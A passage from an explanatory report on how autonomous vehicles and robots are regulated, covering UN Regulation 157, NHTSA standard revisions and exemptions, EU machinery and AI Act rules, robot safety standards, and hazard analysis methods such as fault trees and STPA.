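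Even this rule, with its thresholds in hundredths of a second, needs some judgement in conditions it does not describe. The drafters recognised that a system might not fully meet its collision-avoidance duty in those conditions, but the regulation forbids the system to switch itself off in them. It also contains a general duty to avoid any collision that the car can safely avoid without causing another. The maker must demonstrate its approach to untested conditions to an assessor, who inspects the safety analysis as well as the car.

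Its speed limit has also risen. According to the United Nations, the original version took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. Germany had already proposed 130 km/h in September 2020. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, records that Switzerland objected because it was revising its traffic rules around the 60 km/h limit. The higher limit took effect in January 2023, more than two years after the proposal.

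A later amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. All 37 countries present voted for it.

An approval is useful abroad because the cut-in formula is the same everywhere, but mutual recognition is harder to maintain because the system must also obey the traffic rules of each country it drives in. Under a 2026 proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs, a maker would summarise how it had assessed the traffic rules and tested the system for each territory, and the other authorities would be notified at least 30 days before an approval. The trade associations for carmakers and suppliers oppose compulsory advance notice but are willing to share lists of the territories where a system complies.

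### Rules written for a human driver

Regulation 157 was new, so its drafters could write it with automation in mind. Most vehicle rules are older. The US brake standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, dates from 1995 and requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In a car without a driver, no one uses the pedal, and it may be dangerous. The law firm Sidley points out in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that a passenger could press it by accident and override the automated system.

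On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed requiring these controls only in vehicles that a person can drive. In other vehicles, onboard systems would have to apply the brakes, so a design that relied on signals from outside the vehicle would not comply. The required stopping distances would stay the same.

The way they are measured would change, however. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note from another law firm, explains that the measurement now begins when force reaches the pedal, but for a driverless car would begin when the automated system sends the electronic command. NHTSA reasonably regards the two as equivalent for judging brakes. Neither measurement includes the time it takes to notice a hazard and decide to stop, which licensing and traffic law dealt with for human drivers. An automated car could therefore meet the standard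 and never brake for a child, and NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal does not cover whether a car brakes when it should.

Before removing a driver's control or display, regulators therefore have to ask what it was for and who still needs it. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the gear display because it exists to stop drivers from selecting the wrong gear. NHTSA would keep the brake warning light and make it visible from every seat, to help passengers decide whether to ride. The brake pedal is a harder case because it also gives a person a way to stop the car. NHTSA has not yet taken a position on how a passenger should be able to order a stop.

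The review also found a requirement that is now obsolete for all cars. Parking brakes must work by friction because they once had to serve as emergency brakes too. NHTSA proposes to drop this requirement but keep the performance test, in which the parking brake must hold the car for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope.

None of this is law yet. NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period for the brake proposal to 26 August. By early December, the agency had proposed changes to six standards and Morrison expected final rules soon, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

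### Exemptions as a stopgap

Until the standards change, a maker that wants to leave out the brake pedal can ask NHTSA for an exemption if it can show that its vehicle is as safe as one that complies. Exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, avoids needing an exemption by using modified conventional cars that still have a steering wheel and pedals.

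Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, took the other route with a carriage-like vehicle whose seats face each other. In July 2026 it became the first company to win US approval for paid rides in a vehicle without human controls, as Roy (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. It may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years but may not sell any to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and NHTSA can adjust the conditions in response.

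An exemption can therefore impose closer supervision than the rule it replaces. The brake pedal standard doesn't cover how a car behaves in traffic, whereas Zoox has to keep reporting. The disadvantage is that officials negotiate these terms one company at a time. NHTSA had proposed a wider voluntary programme that would have granted exemptions in return for reporting and public disclosure, but withdrew it in June 2026. According to Crowell, the agency expected few companies to join. An industry group had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits, while the National Safety Council wanted participation to be compulsory.

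Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without applying for an exemption. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why. IT之家 reports that Tesla's extended deadline to answer passed on 30 October without further news, and that the company has since launched the service in Dallas and set a date for Miami. Under self-certification, even a rule that anybody can check in minutes may not be enforced until after the cars are carrying passengers.

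### Testing how a car drives

Changing the equipment rules removes obstacles for driverless cars but does not establish that they drive well. NHTSA plans to address this with a separate rulemaking (RIN 2127-AM99) on what it calls behavioural competencies, which are driving abilities a car would have to demonstrate in objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The tests would reflect how and where the car is meant to drive itself. NHTSA also intends to identify measures that predict and track safety outcomes.

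Recent failures, which no rule about pedals or mirrors would have caught, suggest what such a list might include. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

The plan is at an early stage. In July NHTSA said it would first ask the public and industry for comments, and that it aimed to finish before the current presidential term ends. By December it was developing the tests with an industry consortium in a project called ASCEND, which stages traffic with many movable vehicles and dummy pedestrians. IT之家 reports that NHTSA had run pilot tests of junction scenarios on its own site with several unnamed companies.

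US law requires objective standards, which makes prescriptive rules for autonomous vehicles difficult to write. Objective tests must be repeatable, so a junction test has to fix the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. But a construction zone is dangerous partly because its layout is new to every car that arrives, and manufacturers could rehearse for a fixed layout. To make rehearsal harder, NHTSA could draw each test at random from a published range. Two manufacturers might then face tests of different difficulty, which would reduce the equal treatment that makes prescriptive rules attractive.

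### Turning a rule into logic

Engineers would like to go beyond sample tests and prove that a car's software always obeys the rules. To do that, they first have to translate the rules into statements that a computer can check. The lane-keeping rule in Regulation 157 looks like an easy place to start. At its simplest, it becomes:

ALWAYS (system active → car in lane)

The arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". But the regulation lets a suitably equipped car cross the marking on purpose in four situations. The statement then becomes:

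ALWAYS (system active AND car not in lane → changing lanes OR evading a collision OR making way for an emergency vehicle OR passing an obstacle)

This formula is close to the regulation's text but almost useless as a check. If the software itself determines when it is "evading a collision", it could apply that label to every drift out of lane and still satisfy the formula. The engineer needs a definition that does not depend on the software's own label. The regulation supplies one for evasion, defining a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid the collision. A checker can calculate that if it can predict where the other car will go.

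The remaining exceptions are less helpful. A car may leave its lane to make way for an ambulance where national rules or the "common practise" of other road users require it, but no sensor can measure common practice. It may edge round an obstacle only if a normal lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre "can be considered not to increase the risk". This wording leaves open who judges the risk and what it is compared with. An engineer can pick a number for acceptable risk, but would then be writing part of the law.

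A subtler problem is that the rule sets no deadline. After making way for the ambulance, the car must return to its lane once the situation has passed. If the formula requires it to return immediately, a car that waits two seconds for a gap in traffic breaks the law. If the formula requires it to return eventually, no recording can prove a breach, because the car might still return after the recording ends. The engineer therefore has to choose a deadline.

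Numerical rules still need interpretation. A 2020 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, already sought to clarify the cut-in requirement and the definition of an imminent collision, among other passages. A proof about the planner also covers only the information the planner receives. If worn paint or snow hides the lane marking, the software may prove that the car is in a lane that does not exist.

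Some industries still give engineers far clearer rules than others. Developers of driverless cars and pilotless aircraft can start from the clear rules that exist for human drivers and pilots, and researchers have formalised some of these rules and proved that an autonomous system obeys them. Nuclear and space robots do such varied work that their sectors rely mainly on general safety principles. A principle such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable can apply to a new kind of machine, but "reasonably practicable" can't be formalised without a judgement about cost and benefit. Researchers are working with regulators in both sectors on guidelines that are specific enough to verify.

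The difficulty of translating rules into logic is useful because it exposes gaps, such as a missing deadline or an undefined exception. The drafter can then settle these openly instead of leaving them to a programmer.

### How fixed rules fail

A developer that knows the test can design a system to pass it. Regulation 157 requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h and whom the car would otherwise hit within 0.2 metres of its centre line. A developer could tune a system to that scenario and neglect pedestrians who run. Such a system would pass comfortably at the specified values but deteriorate sharply just outside them, so an assessor can look for this problem by varying the speed or the angle. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, now adds a "robustness layer" of extra complexity and variation to its standard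 scenarios.

Situations that a test doesn't cover cause problems even when nobody is gaming the test. These problems tend to be discovered through recalls and complaints about cars that comply with every standard, as happened with Waymo's cars in construction zones. NHTSA can act on such cases because it can also order recalls for safety defects, whether or not a car has broken a specific rule. Without that power, a regulator relying on prescriptive rules would have to wait for someone to write one about construction zones.

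Prescriptive rules can fall behind technology, as the friction parking brake requirement did, or require more than current technology can reliably do. The US rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in tests that current systems struggle to pass. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

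That episode can support arguments for or against fixed rules. The original deadline was too optimistic, but measured limits let the agency see how far the cars fell short, which a duty to brake "adequately" would have hidden. NHTSA is also asking for data on unnecessary braking. A test that counted only collisions would miss this problem, so a car that braked at every shadow might pass.

All these faults last longer when regulators are slow to amend the rules. NHTSA first asked for comments on regulatory barriers to driverless cars in February 2018. It updated the crash-protection standards in 2022, but did not propose removing the requirement for a gear display, a small and apparently uncontroversial change, until March 2026. NHTSA expected that, without the amendment, manufacturers would apply for exemptions rather than fit the display, so such delays leave regulators deciding case by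 case.

### Minimum rules beneath other approaches

Defenders of prescriptive rules can accept most of this criticism and still want to keep the rules as a minimum. Morrison argues, roughly, that regulators should remove the requirements that dictate a design and keep those that measure performance. A driverless car would no longer need a brake pedal but would still have to stop in the same distance as any other car. Regulation 157 combines the approaches by setting fixed limits for familiar situations and having the maker's safety analysis inspected for the rest.

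This seems right, because a maker's written argument for safety can be long, persuasive and mistaken, while the result of a stopping test does not depend on how well the maker writes. The test also saves the assessor from re-examining the physics of brakes, which leaves more time for the learned components, where the difficult questions are.

The danger is that makers treat a minimum as a target. A maker that has passed every test may see no reason to look further, and after an accident it may offer its certificates as proof that it did enough. As with management duties, the remedy is to keep a general duty in force alongside the specific one. The warehouse robot's maker would have to meet the 1.2-metre limit whatever it argued about its person detector, and would still be responsible for cases the limit does not cover.

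## Using technical standards to show compliance

The hypothetical rule about stopping distance set the 1.2-metre limit in the law itself. European machinery law mostly leaves such numbers to engineers on standards committees. Lawmakers therefore don't have to amend the law whenever brakes improve, but workers' safety comes to depend on standards that legislators didn't write.

### From legal requirement to CE marking

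The European Union's new machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, lists essential requirements in an annex. One is that guards and protective devices must be at "an adequate distance from the danger zone". An inspector cannot measure "adequate", so the technical standard ISO 13855 gives a formula for the minimum distance. It multiplies the speed at which a person approaches by the time the machine takes to stop, then adds an allowance for reaching past the sensor. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the machine takes half a second to stop, the sensor must detect the person at least 0.8 metres plus the allowance from the moving parts.

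The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard like this, assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a machine that follows this harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on sensor placement gives no presumption about the brakes. Makers may show compliance in another way, but they then have to make the whole argument themselves. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an unsuitable standard, and no suitable one is expected, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

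Once the maker has designed the machine and compiled the technical documentation, it follows one of three routes to show compliance. For most machines, it checks compliance itself. Part B of the regulation's first annex lists riskier products, such as chainsaws and devices that detect people. Makers of these products may check compliance themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. Makers of Part A products, such as vehicle lifts, must always use a notified body. The notified body can examine the design, approve the maker's quality system or check a single unit.

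Finally, the maker signs a declaration taking responsibility for compliance and affixes the CE marking. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. A CE marking without a number therefore indicates that the maker assessed its own machine.

### How the route applies to the warehouse robot

The regulation does not list autonomous mobile robots as a category, so the maker can assess the robot as a whole. The maker probably buys the laser scanner from a specialist, which has to follow the Part B route. The person detector is harder to classify because its classification depends on what the maker relies on it for.

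Under the regulation, a safety function serves a protective measure against a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. If the maker relies on the detector to slow the robot before a worker steps out between two racks, the detector performs a safety function. If the maker instead relies on the scanner and a limit of 0.5 metres per second near the racks, the detector only helps the robot work efficiently. The same neural network can therefore fall under different rules in two robots.

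| Part of the robot | Place in the regulation's first annex | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole robot | Not listed | The robot's maker |
| Scanner from a supplier | Part B | The supplier, if it fully follows suitable standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Built-in detector, for efficiency only | Not listed | The robot's maker |
| Built-in detector, as a safeguard | Part A if its behaviour is "self-evolving"; otherwise not listed | A notified body if Part A applies; otherwise the robot's maker |

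Even where Part A applies to a built-in detector, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The notified body would examine how well the detector finds people, and the maker would remain responsible for showing that the planner slows the robot in time.

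Machines with self-evolving behaviour must meet extra design requirements. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. They must also record data on safety-related decisions. The law requires this data to be kept for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

### The dispute over frozen models

Part A covers systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model, such as the warehouse robot's detector, counts.

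Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from machine learning itself, whether or not the learning continues after sale. Intertek would include pre-trained networks and frozen models produced by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. The company sells testing and certification, so it would benefit from this reading, and it cites no provision that settles the question.

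The regulation's wording better supports the narrow reading, on which only systems that change in use are self-evolving. Makers must assess hazards that could arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen detector's behaviour is not meant to evolve. Another provision forbids dangerous changes to settings or rules that the machine generates, including during its "learning phase". Both passages seem to describe a machine that changes after its maker has finished building it.

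The purpose of Part A supports the broad reading. The Commission must place a product that poses a serious risk in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. Both reasons apply to a person detector that no longer learns. The narrow reading would also leave Part A with little to cover because, as Intertek points out, few systems keep learning once in use.

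On balance, the narrow reading fits the wording better, although the broad one is closer to the reasons for outside assessment. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Commission's official guide will not be binding, and the drafting group had still not fully agreed on its drafts on AI safety functions in October 2026, according to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a firm that sells compliance software.

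The dispute matters less for a detector sold separately as a safety device. It belongs in Part B because it detects people, and if no harmonised standard fully covers it, its maker needs a notified body under either reading. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) suggest that no such standard is close. The representative of CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and thought few machines used AI for safety. The Commission added that a late standard would not exempt anyone from third-party assessment.

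The narrow reading therefore mainly benefits a firm that builds its own detector into its own robot, which is hard to defend as safety policy. Such a firm also takes a legal risk by relying on the narrow reading, because if a court later adopts the broad reading, every robot the firm assessed itself will lack the required examination.

### Why machinery moved within the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general rules for artificial intelligence, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include some AI safety components in products that other EU laws regulate. An annex lists those laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, alongside those laws. For products covered by Section B, lawmakers have to write corresponding requirements into the product laws.

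The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I in July 2026. For high-risk AI in machinery, the Act's test for what counts as high-risk still applies, along with a new article on testing in real-world conditions and some final provisions. The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) will apply once the machinery regulation contains the high-risk requirements.

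The Commission must add those requirements to the machinery regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards on AI exist, a maker that follows the relevant AI Act standards will be presumed to conform with the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

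The lawmakers cited the possible overlap between the two laws, the specific nature of machinery and the need to simplify the rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the practical benefit for makers is that, in principle, they will no longer need one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine.

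EUROGIP cautions that the effect in practice depends on delegated acts that have not yet been written. White & Case's legal summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, similarly describes machinery law as joining the laws that need additional legislation before high-risk rules exist. The move creates no formal gap, because the start date for high-risk AI in products is August 2028 in both sections. But the AI Act's duties would have applied to machinery automatically on that date, and they now depend on the Commission completing the delegated acts. The law sets a deadline for those acts but has no provision for what happens if the Commission misses it.

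The list of duties to transfer also leaves out the AI Act's article on organisations that use high-risk systems, which requires employers to inform workers before introducing such a system. National workplace law may fill that gap, though not necessarily in the same way in every country.

An AI safety component is high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product needs third-party assessment. If frozen models do not count as "self-evolving", a detector built into the warehouse robot therefore avoids both the notified body and the future AI requirements. The delegated acts on AI cannot correct this, because they cover only systems that are already high-risk. However, the Commission has a separate power to add categories to Part A. Naming learned safety functions there, whether or not they are frozen, would settle the question sooner than waiting for a court case.

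A single set of rules for each machine is a sensible aim, but the objections should be taken seriously because the EU has removed the general rules before writing their replacements.

### What the main robot standards require

Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards set general principles, such as how to assess risk. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, such as the position of sensors (ISO 13855). Type C standards cover a particular kind of machine, and most robot standards are Type C.

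ISO 10218:2025 is the main standard for industrial robots. Its first part is for the company that makes the robot, usually an arm, and its second is for the company that installs it with tools, conveyors and guards. The division matters because an arm that is safe for people to touch can injure them when it holds a knife. For this reason, the 2025 edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. It also includes guidance on limiting the force and pressure of contact with people, which used to be in a separate document.

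The warehouse robot is closer to the driverless trucks covered by ISO 3691-4. That standard sets a required reliability for the system that detects people, and tests detection with cylinders that represent a leg and a person lying on the floor. A laser scanner can pass such a test because it responds to any object, but a neural network trained to find people might correctly ignore a cylinder. The test would then give the examiner little evidence of whether the network can recognise a worker in a hooded coat.

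ISO 13482 deals with robots that help people directly. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, devices that support a person's movements and robots that carry people. It lists wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards. The maker can make decisions more reliable or limit the harm from wrong ones, but the standard gives no figure for how often a robot may decide wrongly. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely.

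None of these standards fits a humanoid robot well, because most of them assume that stopping makes a machine safer. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that balance actively. The drafters have to decide what counts as a safe stop, for example whether the robot should kneel before the power goes off and how far away people must stay. Until they finish, makers have to combine older standards with their own risk analysis.

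### Failure rates and what they leave out

Machinery standards grade safety functions by how rarely they fail. ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels, from a to e. The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and its counterpart for machinery, IEC 62061, uses only SIL 1 to 3. Both scales express the average number of dangerous failures per hour, those that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

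| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

ISO 3691-4 requires level d for the system that detects people. At the weaker end of that level, a robot running continuously would have a dangerous failure about once every 114 years. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, could have four a year. Most would hurt nobody, because someone would also have to be in the robot's way before the fault was noticed.

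Engineers can calculate these failure rates because electronic parts fail at fairly stable rates. They can also lower them by adding a second channel, such as another circuit that stops the robot if the first one breaks. Besides a low failure rate, the levels have other requirements, including suitable circuit designs and careful software development. But the software development procedures check software against a specification, and the person detector has no complete specification.

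The rate for random hardware faults therefore does not include a detector's misjudgements. Suppose the warehouse robot meets 20 workers an hour and its detector misses one in 10,000. It would then miss a worker once every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for level d. The scanner would make most of these misses harmless, but the camera and computer could qualify for level d even without it, because the misses are not hardware failures.

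Converting the misses to an hourly rate and adding them to the hardware rate would be misleading, because misses cluster in particular conditions. A detector that cannot recognise hooded coats may miss the same worker every morning in January and nobody in July, so the rate depends on the warehouse and the season as much as on the robot. A second camera using the same network would not help much, since both channels would make the same mistake at the same time.

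### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

A driver-assistance system can brake for a shadow while all its parts are working correctly. Carmakers encountered this problem early, and the industry responded with ISO 21448, published in 2022. The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality", defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequately specified, not capable enough, or misused in foreseeable ways. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the car's electronics.

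The maker first describes what the function should do and where. It then looks for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For the warehouse robot, one might be a person wearing a dark coat in a dim aisle. The maker can respond by improving the detector, adding a different kind of sensor, or restricting the operating domain to better lighting or lower speeds. It then tests the result and keeps looking for problems after the product is in use.

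ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Once somebody has tested the hooded coat, it is a known hazard and the maker can work on it directly. Unknown hazards are harder to address because nobody can list them. The maker has to search for them by varying test conditions and running the system in realistic surroundings, then argue that few enough remain.

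The ISO 21448 method describes the detector's problem far better than a performance level does, but it is much less definite because the standard sets no general pass mark. The maker must choose its own criterion for acceptable risk and justify it, so an assessor has to judge that argument as well as the test results. Because ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, a robot maker that uses the method gains no presumption of conformity under machinery law.

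There is less guidance for machinery. IBF Solutions points to two technical reports, ISO/TR 22100-5 on machine learning in machinery and ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI. Technical reports give engineers information but do not set requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim compliance with them.

### Late, expensive and written by industry

Standards can be slow to arrive, as they have been under the new regulation. The Commission requested new machinery standards in January 2025 and wanted the most urgent within a year. In April 2026, officials were still preparing the first list of standards under the regulation, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). They and the standards bodies were reviewing about 670 existing standards to see which could carry over. The Commission planned to attach restrictions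 to old standards that did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218:2025 a presumption of conformity under the old machinery directive in September 2026. The same decision repeals the directive's whole list of standards on 20 January 2027, so the presumption lasts less than five months. After that, robot makers will have the presumption only if the standard is referenced under the new regulation.

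The official guide is late as well. IBF Solutions reports that by November 2026 the expert group had approved chapters on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The explanations of autonomous mobile machines were unfinished, so a company preparing a warehouse robot for January had no official advice on autonomy.

In the system's defence, the essential requirements apply whether or not a standard exists, and a premature standard could entrench bad practice for years. For products in Part B, a missing standard also means more outside scrutiny, because the maker loses the right to assess its own product. The delay then mainly burdens makers, provided that notified bodies know what to look for. For the built-in detector under the narrow reading, though, a missing standard triggers no outside check.

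Critics also object to the price of standards. A single ISO standard often costs more than 100 Swiss francs and refers to others that the reader must also buy, so a small firm or a worker's representative may have to pay to learn what the law expects in practice. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that two campaign groups had requested, because such standards form part of EU law.

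The ruling favoured open access but also delayed standards that manufacturers needed. According to the April 2025 minutes, CEN and CENELEC stopped offering any machinery standards for listing because of the copyright problem. They resumed with their own standards in October 2024, but the problem remained for ISO and IEC texts, which make up 49 per cent of the roughly 800 harmonised machinery standards. Standards bodies rely on sales to fund their work, but that does not justify charging people to read what is effectively law, and public funding would be a better solution.

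Manufacturers also supply much of the expertise on standards committees, and pay for their employees' time. They know the machines best, but they stand to benefit from requirements that their products already meet. Others have some influence, since a consumer organisation and a trade union institute take part in the Commission's expert group, and any EU country can formally object to a standard.

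A government's objection to a standard can succeed, but it may take years. In September 2023, the Commission notified other countries that Germany wanted it to delist a standard for garden shredders. The Commission kept the standard but published a restriction about ejected objects in 2026. France has used accident data to challenge a standard for ride-on lawnmowers that can overturn, and that challenge was still under discussion in April 2026. While an objection is pending, manufacturers can generally keep relying on a standard that a government considers unsafe.

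Another weakness is that most of the around 300 standards screened in a study for the Commission did not use up-to-date data on people's body sizes. This may be neglect rather than self-interest, but it matters for robots because their sensors and force limits have to suit the people around them. Smaller or older workers would have had more reason than a manufacturer to ask whose measurements a committee was using.

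The Commission planned to propose reforms in the third quarter of 2026, aimed at listing standards faster, making them easier to obtain and involving more small firms. There is a strong case for relying on standards for brakes, scanners and sensor positions, where engineers agree on what to measure. Committees lack settled knowledge about learned components such as person detectors, and the planned reforms would not give them the knowledge they need to specify one.

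### China's plan for humanoid standards

China is trying to standardise humanoid robots much earlier. A draft plan from August 2026 sets a target of at least 100 standards for them, while ISO is still drafting its first safety standard for industrial robots that balance. The plan starts from the government's aim of developing the industry, whereas European standards are requested to satisfy a legal requirement.

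Early standards can improve safety. If makers agree on how to measure a fall or report a fault, buyers can compare robots and investigators can compare accidents. But the plan's 100 standards could include vocabularies, connectors and battery formats as well as safety limits, so the total is a poor measure of how well the plan would protect people. Chinese law also distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, and a maker may ignore a recommended standard unless a contract or another rule requires it. A numerical target may also encourage committees to write standards for whatever is easiest to specify, rather than for the hard problems of stopping safely and recognising people.

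The plan could still affect robots sold in Europe. About half of the EU's harmonised machinery standards come from ISO or IEC, so a country that brings finished drafts and test data to those organisations can influence what later earns a presumption of conformity in Europe. The Commission's review of its standardisation law called for a stronger EU presence in international standards bodies.

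## Analysing hazards and making the safety case

No standard yet specifies how well a person detector must work, so the maker of the warehouse robot has to find out for itself how the detector could contribute to an injury, and then convince somebody else that it has done enough. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power have done both for decades. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that these engineers' established processes still apply to autonomous systems. Engineers do have to add methods for perception and decision-making, especially where these rely on machine learning.

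### Analysing failures

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer starts by listing every component, then records how each can fail and what each failure would do to the machine. An entry for the warehouse robot might record that the camera can stop sending images, leaving the detector without input, and that the planner must stop the robot when this happens.

A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose a worker stands in an open aisle, well ahead of the robot. The robot hits her only if the detector misses her and the scanner fails to trigger a stop. If the detector misses her once in 1,000 encounters and the scanner fails once in 100,000, multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 100 million encounters.

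That multiplication assumes the two failures are independent. If dust coats both the camera and the scanner, they will tend to fail together, and the true figure could be close to one in 100,000. An experienced analyst would look for a common cause like this, but could more easily miss that the tree has no branch for the worker who steps out half a metre ahead, because nothing fails in that accident.

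*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects real accidents of this kind, including the following two, in which no part had broken. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs that signalled to the software when to shut down the descent engines. The sensors normally produced false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, stayed shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened and applied high power, which sped the aircraft up until it hit an embankment.

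### STPA in four steps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to anticipate such accidents. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to danger in particular circumstances even if every component works as designed.

In the first step, the analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured worker, and then the system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas call these states hazards. In this case, their hazard is a robot too close to a person to stop in time, whereas the ISO/IEC guide would count the 300 kg moving robot as the hazard. Inverting Leveson and Thomas's hazard gives the constraint that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. Because the worst conditions include a person the robot has not yet detected,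 this constraint already covers the gap between the racks.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The warehouse manager sets the speed limits and the layout of the racks. Below her, the fleet software assigns routes, the planner in each robot chooses speeds, and the motors carry out the planner's commands. Information travels back up through wheel sensors, the person detector and near-miss reports. Every controller, human or software, acts on a process model, which is its current picture of the situation and which, in the Moscow pilots' case, was wrong.

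The third step goes through each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. The planner's command to slow to 0.5 metres per second gives these examples:

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | The robot passes a gap at full speed while a worker stands behind the rack |
| The planner gives it when it causes danger | The robot slows sharply in front of a worker who is pushing a trolley close behind it |
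| The planner gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot starts to slow when the worker has already stepped out |
| The planner ends it too soon or keeps it up too long | The robot speeds up again when the worker disappears behind a stack of boxes |

In the fourth step the analyst works out why each of these could happen. The robot that speeds up too soon does so because its detector correctly reports that no person is visible, and its planner treats "not visible" as "not there". A new requirement could fix this, for example that the robot stays slow until it has passed the gap. The analyst may also find that staff have filled the shelving so high that the camera can no longer see through it, and that the fleet software has no record of this. The speed limit must therefore also apply to every place where goods can block the view, whether or not the detector reports anybody.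 The analyst also considers proper commands that the machine fails to carry out, as when the wheels slip on a dusty floor.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios they found and many more, at lower cost. They developed STPA and refer readers to presentations at their own workshops for the comparisons, so the claim needs independent support. Finding more scenarios also may not reduce accidents. STPA doesn't give probabilities, so a manufacturer that needs a failure rate for its brakes still needs a fault tree. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written for Finland's VTT research centre, recommends STPA as a supplement to traditional analysis, which seems the right way to use it.

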